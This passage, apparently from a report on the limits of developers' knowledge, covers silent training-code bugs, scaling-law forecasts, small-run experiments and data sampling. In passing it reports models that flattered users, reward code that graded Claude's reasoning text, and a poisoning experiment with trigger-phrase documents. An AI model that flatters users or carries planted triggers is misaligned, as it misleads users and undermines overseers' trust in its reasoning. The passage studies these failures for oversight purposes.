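OpenAI also chose what to publish about both cases. The Times' interviews provide some independent evidence on the flattery, but the figures on goblins come only from the company. Developers may also be more willing to describe a fault once they have explained it, which would make tracing look more successful than it is. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing such problems, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new reports. It said that it would now report behaviour it had not yet fully explained or corrected. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", in a statement quoted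 in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws mostly on companies' public reports, warns that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

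## What engineers know and miss in training code and training runs

A training run can do something other than what its developers believe, and months or even years can pass before anyone notices. Training code should be the part of the process they understand best, because they can read it, but it consists of many programs by many authors.

### What the software has to do

Before a model can learn from a text, the training software turns it into tokens and groups them into batches. For conversations, the software also marks where each turn begins and ends, and applies a loss mask, which selects the tokens whose prediction errors count in training. The mask usually leaves out the user's words, so that the model learns to write only the replies.

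Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers usually leave this work to numerical libraries, which contain kernels, short programs written for a particular kind of chip. A library may use one kernel for short texts and another for long ones.

Engineers also have to divide the work among chips. The finished weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, but each chip that trained it has 141 gigabytes of memory. *K2-Horizon* reports that the team's training framework, xLLM, splits the weights of each layer among eight neighbouring chips and gives each group of eight a different part of the batch. The chips exchange partial results within every layer and combine their adjustments to the weights after every batch.

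Reinforcement learning adds a program that generates the model's attempts at tasks. It also adds many environments for the model to work in, such as a sandbox for running code, a search engine or a simulated user. Each environment needs a grader.

The K2 Team lists eight code repositories for making the data used in later training stages, three for pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and two for reinforcement learning and merging weights. xLLM in turn relies on outside software such as PyTorch, a general library for building neural networks.

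Engineers depend on a lot of code written by people they have never met. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before a long run. Tests of three open frameworks with five recent open models found 61 problems, 27 of which were caused by software the framework depended on rather than by the framework's own code. The paper also cites a study of such dependencies in which half the bugs were discovered in a different library from the one that had introduced them.

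### Why a faulty run can look normal

Mistakes in ordinary software often cause a crash or an obviously wrong result. Mistakes in training code tend to be harder to notice, because training keeps adjusting the weights to reduce whatever penalty the program calculates. The penalty still falls if the program calculates it on the wrong tokens or loses part of each adjustment. The result may be a slightly worse model, and the developers have no better one to compare it with.

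Even severe damage can go unnoticed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, sub-networks of which it uses only a few for each token. When one framework loaded the model, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each expert. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions did not reveal the error. The penalty started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 26 million instead of 23 per cent. Training then brought the penalty down, and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training, which did not consider how high the penalty was. An engineer who knew the expected starting value would have stopped the run at once.

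Wen and colleagues call 32 of the 61 problems silent, meaning the run continued without an error message while the penalty, or loss, kept falling.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss mask differed from the official version | 12 | 11 | The mask left out the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop |
| Layers failed when split among chips or run with other kernels | 14 | 6 | Some weights received eight times the correct gradient |
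| Failures depended on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Memory use grew with the square of the length, and the run stopped at step 2 |
| The software lost or misapplied adjustments | 7 | 4 | 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The software did not restore the step count, and the loss differed by up to 3.7 per cent |
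| Conversion between file formats altered the model | 10 | 5 | The swapped rows and columns in gpt-oss-20b |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | Every chip was busy, but the first step never finished |

Rounding explains the weights that stayed the same. To save memory, the run stored its weights only in a format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000005, a typical adjustment is also about 0.000005, which is too small to reach the next value, so the weight rounds back to what it was. xLLM avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

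Watching whole runs was a poor way to find silent faults. Of the 61 faults, 21 were first found this way, but only one of those was silent. Comparing separate parts of the training software with a trusted reference was the first method to reveal 29 of the 32 silent faults.

Silent faults occur in established software libraries as well as in new models. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reproduced 77 silent bugs from 1,168 reported issues with TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. In a study that Wen and colleagues cite, about 24 per cent of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks had produced wrong results without a crash. *TTrace* (2025) found three new silent bugs in the latest stable versions of two NVIDIA libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. These counts include only bugs that somebody found, so they probably understate how common silent bugs are.

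*torchtest2* (2026) looked at 18 silent training errors from an earlier collection and judged that testing the model by itself would miss 15 of them. These 15 included data lost in transfers between chips and a missing instruction in a user's training loop.

Choices that are reasonable separately can also combine into a fault. *Numbat* (2026) describes an early run with newly written training software that stalled at about a fifth of its target score for 43 passes through the data. The stall used about a day and a half of machine time before anyone noticed it, because nothing had crashed and the loss was falling. The developers blamed a combination of three plausible choices about the starting weights and the use of less precise numbers. A control run with more precise numbers recovered within seven steps, which masked the problem.

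### An averaging error in widely used libraries

In October 2024, engineers corrected a mistake in how several popular libraries averaged the penalty during gradient accumulation, a method for training on large batches with limited memory. The software uses the gradient to work out how to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of a chip that can process eight texts at a time. The chip processes four mini-batches of eight, and the software adds up the gradients before adjusting the weights. The result should be the same as processing all 32 texts at once.

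Suppose there are two mini-batches, each with one text:

| | Tokens | Average penalty per token | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 900 | 2 | 1,800 |
| Short text | 100 | 4 | 400 |

The average penalty over all 1,000 tokens is 2,200 / 1,000, or 2.2. The faulty software averaged each mini-batch separately and then averaged the results, which gives (2 + 4) / 2, or 3. In the faulty version, each token of the short text counts nine times as much as each token of the long one, so the model still learns from both but learns more from the short text than anyone intended.

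In general, if mini-batch *i* has *m*ᵢ tokens with a total penalty of *L*ᵢ, and there are *n* mini-batches, the two calculations are

correct: (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ) / (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ)

faulty: (*L*₁/*m*₁ + … + *L*ₙ/*m*ₙ) / *n*

They give the same result if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, so a test with texts of equal length would not have revealed the mistake. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, say the mistake harmed everyone's training, including pretraining. By their formulas, though, it would have made little difference to a run like K2-Horizon's pretraining, which used sequences of equal length. Fine-tuning on conversations was more vulnerable because conversations vary a lot in length.

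In October 2024, Benjamin Marie found that runs with gradient accumulation showed a higher loss than runs without it. A researcher had already noticed the discrepancy in 2021. Many people blamed rounding, but the discrepancy remained when researchers added up the gradients with more precise numbers. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, tried leaving out the division by the number of tokens. The loss curves for all settings then matched, so the division had to be the cause. They also gave a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but it assumes that a long text has the same total penalty as a short one. If the short text in the example were easier to predict, the faulty average would be too low.

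Each piece of code worked as designed. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the company's model code included a default loss function that divided by the number of tokens it received. This was correct for a whole batch, but the company's training program called the function on each mini-batch without supplying the whole batch's token count. Hugging Face admitted that the problem had surprised it, and released a fix in less than 24 hours. The main change replaced one line of code with two. The fix corrected future runs but not the models people had already trained, and neither company estimated how much worse those models were.

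### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Rounding makes training results depend on the order of the arithmetic, though it did not cause the averaging error. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

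In reinforcement learning, developers usually have one program generate the model's attempts and another calculate the adjustments to its weights. Both programs load the same weights, but they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in kernels, order of addition and numerical precision. As a result, the training program treats attempts as the current model's own when a slightly different model in effect wrote them. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference can change which experts process a token.

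The average mismatch is small. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured 0.0008 nats per token (a nat is a unit for the difference between two sets of probabilities) in a standard setup for a related kind of training. But *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the two programs' probabilities for a few extreme tokens could differ by as much as 1.0, which means one program treated the token as practically certain and the other as practically impossible.

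Engineers know what causes this mismatch, can measure it token by token, and can partly correct for it. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 20 per cent and the training program gives it 10 per cent, the software can halve that token's weight in the update. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the earlier tokens that led up to it.

The order of additions can also change from one run of a program to the next, so engineers may be unable to repeat a run exactly. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs with the same random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

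Such variation can hide small faults. One of Amazon's checks compares the gradient from a single training step with a reference and allows a difference of up to four times the measured noise. Runs with no known fault reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and runs that failed because of a known fault started at 4.35. The limit narrowly separated the two groups in these tests, but a fault with a smaller effect would have passed.

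### Loss spikes

Training runs also go wrong in visible ways that engineers can't fully explain. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained a model with 175 billion weights on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged several times, rising instead of falling. The engineers found they could continue by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, with a lower learning rate.

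*COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss, while training the PaLM model. To recover from a spike, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. This got the run going again but did not show what, if anything, was wrong with the batch.

K2-Horizon offers some evidence on whether the data cause the spikes. Two of its models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger one 105, including those in stretches of training that the team later discarded. The data alone can't explain that difference, so whether a batch causes a spike must also depend on the model and its settings.

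The largest K2-Horizon model was the least stable. Software restarted it automatically when the loss spiked, usually from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases the run had to go back to an earlier one. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Over ten such resumes, six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more spikes appeared about a thousand steps later. The run resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint before a deeper rollback helped.

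The K2 Team does not name a cause for these spikes. It looked for a warning sign in the size of the gradients, but found one only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun. It suspects spikes continued late into training because the learning rate was kept at its peak. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the software can restart from one checkpoint, because repeated failures alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back.

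Engineers understand some spikes. In the COPUS experiments, many occurred just after the batch size increased. The learning rate increased at the same time, but the optimiser, the software that sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was still using a running average of earlier gradients. The adjustments were too large for a few steps, until the average reflected the newer gradients.

Developers have also found remedies by experiment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that limiting certain activations to between −10 and 10 made training noticeably more stable. Updating the router, the part of the model that chooses experts, out of step with the rest also helped. When DeepSeek's software detects a spike, it now rewinds training a short way and uses the second method for a while.

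A model's test scores can change sharply during training even when the loss curve is smooth. During mid-training of the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss.

### Reasoning text that reached the graders

A run can also break one of its developers' rules without producing any numerical error. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic generally keeps this text out of the reward so that training does not shape it directly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error let reward code read the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface,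 for office work, and for a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic checks its environments before training. It said it had found and fixed many problems this way, but it had not measured how well the checks worked. It is also uncertain how much the error changed the model's reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning text) criticises the company for repeating the error. A separate error of the same kind had already affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after noticing it. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for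 making sure every environment hid the reasoning.

Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the two earlier models should have taken a few person-hours, for instance by reading a random sample of what the graders received. It estimates that setting up a process to catch faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, and the estimate benefits from hindsight because it covers the time needed to look for one known fault. After the first error, however, Anthropic also knew what to look for.

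Redwood thinks the direct harm was probably small. In its view, the main consequence so far is that people have somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning text of models that are not very dangerous anyway. It also says the incidents are not representative of Anthropic's safety work, since the company did not rely much on this text in its risk assessment. Redwood is mainly concerned that similar mistakes could do serious damage with more powerful models.

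OpenAI later found similar errors in its own training runs with an automatic scanner it had built. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI compared the grader's scores with and without the reasoning text and found no clear difference. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the effect was probably minor, but pointed out that the tests could have missed a weak effect.

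### Tracing a fault to a line of code

Once engineers suspect a fault in code, they can often explain it completely. Wen and colleagues traced 50 of the 61 problems in Amazon's tests to the code. In one case, a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines stopped because it ran out of memory. The logs showed that the software had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but not which operation needed them. The researchers reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes with long texts, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. They then found an operation in the code whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text, and derived a formula from it that exactly matched all 16 logged requests.

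Nadaf could also split a reward model's score exactly, but the split did not show which components had produced the score. With code, engineers can change the suspected line, rerun the program and see whether the fault disappears. They don't need to know the whole program, because each test narrows down where the fault can be. So the fact that no one person knows all the code supports premise 1 of the "nothing new" reply less than it first appears to. The silent faults support it better, because nobody looks for a fault without a reason to suspect one.

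Diagnosing a training failure can still be slow. Wen and colleagues cite a production platform where serious failures took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose. Amazon now has a coding agent run the checks and investigate any failures, while a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem.

The checks also need a correct reference to compare the code with. For a released model, Amazon uses the official files and, for the model's layers, a published reference implementation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not yet have a suitable implementation, so the check of its layers was inconclusive. If a framework runs the same code as the reference, the comparison can't reveal a bug in that code. A laboratory that invents a new kind of layer has no published implementation to use. Its engineers have to write the reference themselves, so they need to know what the layer's designers meant it to do.

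## What scaling laws and controlled experiments let developers know

Developers can test a training recipe by training small models before they pay for a large one, much as engineers test a line of code by changing it and running the program again. They use the small runs to forecast how the large model will perform and to compare recipes that differ in one ingredient. They can do both without reading the data or knowing what the weights compute.

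### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance changes with its size, its training text or the computing power spent on it. The best-known one predicts the loss, the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

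*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the loss at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. Some loss always remains because nobody can know how every sentence will continue.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
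- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from the limited amount of text, and β sets how fast that shrinks.

The five constants come from measurements, not from a theory of how models learn. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original values were wrong and corrected them:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per weight. For these numbers the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent.

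Doubling either the number of weights or the amount of training text doubles the computing power needed, and at this point either would lower the loss by about 0.017. Because the gains are equal, a developer with a larger budget should increase both at the same rate, which was the main advice of the 2022 paper.

The original constants contradicted that advice. They implied that doubling Chinchilla's text would lower the loss by 0.025, while doubling its weights would lower it by only 0.018, and that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per weight. Besiroglu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading 240 data points off the colours in a published graph. Hoffmann's team then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. They had also reported a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would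 have taken over 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

For two years, anyone who used the 2022 paper's published constants was using values produced by a bug. The paper's advice to train on about 20 tokens per weight still held, because two other methods in the paper had also pointed to that ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and also confirmed the advice.

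### Forecasts made before the result was known

Fitting a curve to old results is easier than predicting a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast for a leading commercial model. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with computing power as the only input, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company forecast the model's final loss on a collection of its own code, without looking at any partial results. OpenAI says the forecast was highly accurate.

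OpenAI published few details, but outsiders can check a newer example. Marin, an open research project, trained the Delphi series of models. The largest has 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using one three-hundredth of the computing power needed to train it. The forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the result.

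Such forecasts also help engineers check their code, since a loss well above the forecast suggests a fault. They are less useful if the small runs had the same fault, because the forecast then includes its effect. A smooth curve also does not predict when a loss spike will interrupt the run.

### What the loss leaves out

Developers can forecast the loss accurately and still miss a change in behaviour, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose a bad habit affects one token in 100,000, and the model's probability for the right token there falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The loss on that token rises by 3.9, but the average loss rises by only 0.00004. Even a forecast as good as Marin's can be wrong by about 0.004, a hundred times as much.

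Test scores are closer to what developers care about, but they are harder to forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also predicted its success rate on all but the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. On another test, scores had fallen as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

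In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Changing the experimental setup could also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one group's models but improved steadily in another's, and the two groups had offered different numbers of answer choices.

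Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They found that accuracy *Q* on many tests followed a simple rule, in which *C* is computing power and *A* and α are constants for each test:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

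They used it to forecast the scores of larger models on 12 tests, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a science test and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These forecasts extrapolated much less far than the forecasts of loss, since the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much computing power as the largest run used to fit the formula. The researchers also had to leave out small models that scored within five points of random guessing.

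Small models' scores on maths problems can give little warning of how well larger models will do, because a model must get every step right to solve a problem. If each problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step it solves 11 per cent of problems, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Accuracy per step may therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Developers who see only the small models' scores have no trend from which to predict that climb.

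Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by making the test easier. They show a model part of the worked solution, or combine its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They measure how scores vary with model size and the amount of help, then use that relationship to predict the score with no help. They tested the method on the Delphi models, the largest of which solves 25.9 per cent of GSM8K problems. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of that model's computing power gave a forecast 13 points too low, while the forecast with hints was less than 3 points off.

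Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers report mainly on cases where some models score zero and others do not, which are especially hard for an ordinary scaling law to predict. The large models also existed already, so this was a test on results held back from the fit rather than a prediction like Marin's.

Forecasts can improve without developers understanding more. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the scaling-law formula with a neural network trained on the records of public models. The network's average error on 66 tests was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard formula, but developers who use it no longer have a short equation to read.

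All of these forecasts concern the loss or scores on tests of ability. OpenAI could not have used them to predict that a model would flatter its users or mention goblins. Experiments on small models can also mislead developers about such traits. Training on insecure code produced almost no hostile answers in weaker models, so a developer who tested the data only on one of them would have had reason to think it was safe.

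### Changing one ingredient at a time

Developers often need to know only which of two recipes is better, and they can find out without predicting either one's exact score. They train a small model on each, keep everything else the same, and use the better recipe for the large run. FineWeb's developers chose their filters this way.

A developer who follows this procedure trains only the winning recipe at full scale, and so never finds out whether a losing one would have done better there. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training both small and large models on every recipe. They prepared 25 versions of a pretraining corpus that differed in their sources, deduplication and filters. On each version they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and they did every run three times with different random starting weights and data order.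 The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours of chip time.

The researchers needed the repeats because luck alone could change the score of a model with a billion weights by a couple of percentage points. They averaged the largest models' scores over ten tests and the three repeats, then checked how often small models' scores had correctly predicted the better corpus of a pair. Scores from models with 150 million weights were right for about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the same computing power, none of the eight scaling-law methods the researchers tried was more accurate than using the small models' scores directly.

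The choice of test mattered a great deal. A very small model could predict the winner on the science questions in ARC Easy, but for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the full run helped. For two programming tests that small models nearly always fail, Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. That raised the share of right decisions from little better than chance to about 80 per cent, but it did not help with two maths tests.

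Developers compare network designs in the same way. Each layer of a language model includes a normalisation step, which keeps its activations within a standard range. The original design put this step after the layer's main calculation (post-norm), and most developers now put it before (pre-norm). The field needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on the change. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) tried to find the answer using only small runs, picking the learning rate and other settings at random for each run.

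| Size of model | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million weights | 511 | 128 |
| 34 million weights | 512 | 128 |
| 134 million weights | 128 | 128 |

The 1,535 runs together used about as much compute as five runs of a model with a billion weights. In these runs, pre-norm reached a lower loss as the models grew, and good settings for it were much easier to find.

However, the researchers already knew which answer the field had reached, and part of their evidence depended on assuming that both designs had the same *E*. Under that assumption, pre-norm stayed ahead, but when they fitted a separate *E* for each design, post-norm eventually overtook it at sizes beyond those they had tested. *E* is hard to estimate from small models because they are still far from that limit.

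### When the small-scale winner loses

A ranking of two recipes from small runs can be wrong for a large model if one recipe improves faster with scale and overtakes the other. Magnusson and colleagues saw many such crossings in their data but could not always tell them from random variation.

Small comparisons of training data are unfair more often than one might expect. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies divide the work. A data team compares corpora using identical settings for every run and recommends the one that performs best. A second team then tunes the large model's settings to suit that corpus. The data team therefore finds the best corpus for its fixed settings, but it needs the one that will be best after tuning.

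Researchers trained a model with 125 million weights on the DataComp-LM corpus and on a version of it with stricter deduplication. The original corpus produced the better model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. To make such comparisons more reliable, the researchers propose training small models with a learning rate far lower than usual. A tiny adjustment to the weights helps if it points in the right direction, whereas a larger one can overshoot by an amount that depends on the data. At the low rate, ranking 23 corpora by the performance of small models gave almost the same order as ranking them with fully tuned models with a billion weights (a rank correlation above 0.95). The low-rate models are too poorly trained to be useful for anything but such comparisons.

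Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that poor settings also explain why many researchers distrust very small models. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune than large ones. Only 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best result for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million.

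Their method is reliable only for changes to the model, because it uses the loss to judge which version is better. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but not if the data differ. Lourie, Hu and Cho give an example with two corpora, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, one corpus seemed to lead to better answers on a conversation test when the researchers measured the loss on web pages, and the other did when they measured it on computer code.

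### Reasons without explanations

Small comparisons often give developers a good reason for a choice without showing why it works. The standard example is a change to the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. In the usual design, the software multiplies the activations by a table of weights and sets negative results to zero. In a gated linear unit (GLU), it multiplies them by two tables and uses one result to scale the other. Shazeer tested several versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Models with these versions predicted missing text better than models with the usual design, and the plain GLU raised the average score on a set of language tests from 72.76 to 73.95. He offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

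Developers have evidence that gating helps, and the joke is about the missing theory. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes in a common setup, mostly in models with 223 million weights. The standard design had a final loss of 1.865. A GLU lowered it to 1.834 and a variant called GeGLU lowered it to 1.807, while three other replacements for the same calculation made no difference or raised the loss. Developers adopted gating, and Marin uses a version of it, as do Krajewski and colleagues. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for gating's success as poorly understood, and looks for them in how gating affects the course of training.

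Doctors and engineers have also relied on things they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. It seems unfair to demand a theory of gating when doctors accepted aspirin because it had worked for decades.

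The comparison with aspirin is reasonable for gating itself, since many teams have used gating in many models. It works less well for a whole language model. Aspirin did not change between 1899 and 1971, and neither did the bodies of the people who took it, so the old experience still applied. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about half a year and changed the rewards along the way. A developer who relies on small training runs is also like someone who has tested a drug only on mice, because the large model may respond differently.

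Doctors and engineers also learned from long records of failure. Steam boilers exploded for decades, and engineers wrote safety rules after examining the wreckage. Large numbers of people have used language models only since late 2022, and faults in training often leave nothing comparable to examine. OpenAI did not set up a regular scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour until September 2026.

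### Which of the five questions small runs answer

Small runs are most useful for explaining why developers made a design choice. A team can say that it kept a filter or a gated layer because models with it beat models without it, and can show the scores. This is a real reason, even if nobody can explain why those models did better. But it is only as good as the comparison, so the team also needs to know which settings and tests it used.

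Developers can also partly predict what a recipe will do. They can forecast the loss very well and many test scores fairly well, but they have no comparable method for a model's habits or values. Developers can do all this without learning what is in the data, just as Magnusson and colleagues could rank 25 corpora without reading any of them.

Developers could get excellent evidence of what caused a behaviour by retraining the model without the suspected cause and comparing the two versions. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a small model, though cheaper to retrain, may never show the behaviour. Developers can also test a fix in small runs, but they have to think of the fix themselves, and they can't be sure it works in the large model until they have trained that model with it.

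Premise 1 of the "nothing new" reply is therefore right that developers often can't explain why a method works, but it understates what else they know. They can say what they compared the method with, how large the difference was and how far they trust the result to hold at a larger scale.

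## What sampling, searching and tracing the data can establish

Developers can learn how well a corpus works from small training runs, but they have to examine the text to find out what it contains. They can read a random sample, search the whole corpus for a phrase, or have a program label every document. They can also start from something the model wrote and try to trace it back to the training documents that led to it.

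### How much a random sample reveals

Suppose that a share *p* of the items in a dataset have a certain fault. A random item is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* items drawn independently are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them has the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic's two errors with reasoning text and the planted documents in the poisoning experiment give an idea of the numbers involved.

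| Fault | Share | Chance that 100 samples include it | Samples for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger error | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Anthropic's smaller error, at most | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |
| Planted text, largest models | 0.00016% | 0.016% | about 1.9 million |

For rare faults, the number of samples in the last column is about 3/*p*. Conversely, someone who reads *n* items without finding a fault can be 95 per cent confident that it affects less than about 3/*n* of the data, so after 100 clean samples it could still affect about 3 per cent.

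The share of planted text is measured in tokens, so taking a sample here means picking a random position in the corpus and reading the document that contains it. The planted documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the other documents were about as long, one person would need about 80 years to read 1.9 million of them.

The formula also assumes that the reader samples from the whole dataset. Anthropic's larger error affected only three kinds of environment, so a sample of only coding tasks, however large, would have missed it. Redwood Research points out that until developers have trained a production model, they may not have a representative sample of their environments to read. The smaller error occurred mostly near the end of training, and Redwood suggests focusing some audits on that period because it may affect the model most.

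Sampling only works if the reader recognises the fault. If she notices it half the time, the effective share falls from *p* to *p*/2, and she can compensate by reading twice as many samples. But a reader who doesn't know that something is a fault will usually miss it in every sample. Someone who doesn't know that graders should never receive the reasoning text could read eight faulty samples in a hundred and approve them all. Redwood thinks that 100 samples would probably have caught the larger error if somebody had told the reader to look for exposed reasoning. It also proposes a test that needs no reader, which is to change only the reasoning text in an attempt and see whether the reward changes.

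### Searching the whole corpus

A search covers every document, so it can find even a single copy of something. Elazar and colleagues ran their counts on one machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory. The software keeps an exact tally of anything with a limited number of possible values, such as document length. There are too many different ten-word phrases for that, so it uses a hash function to assign each phrase to a slot in a fixed-size table. Two phrases occasionally land in the same slot, which makes the count slightly too high. A larger table makes this less likely.

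Searching is difficult when a developer doesn't know what to look for. A developer who knew the trigger phrase from the poisoning experiment could find all 250 planted documents at once, but one who didn't would have to think of something else that sets them apart, such as long runs of improbable tokens. Exact searches also miss reworded text, so developers use programs that classify documents by topic.

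### Labels for every document

Labels for subject, quality or safety, like those the Qwen Team gave its corpus, don't depend on exact wording, but some are wrong. For example, about a quarter of the pages that Godey and colleagues' filter rated highly had lower ratings from the larger model it imitated.

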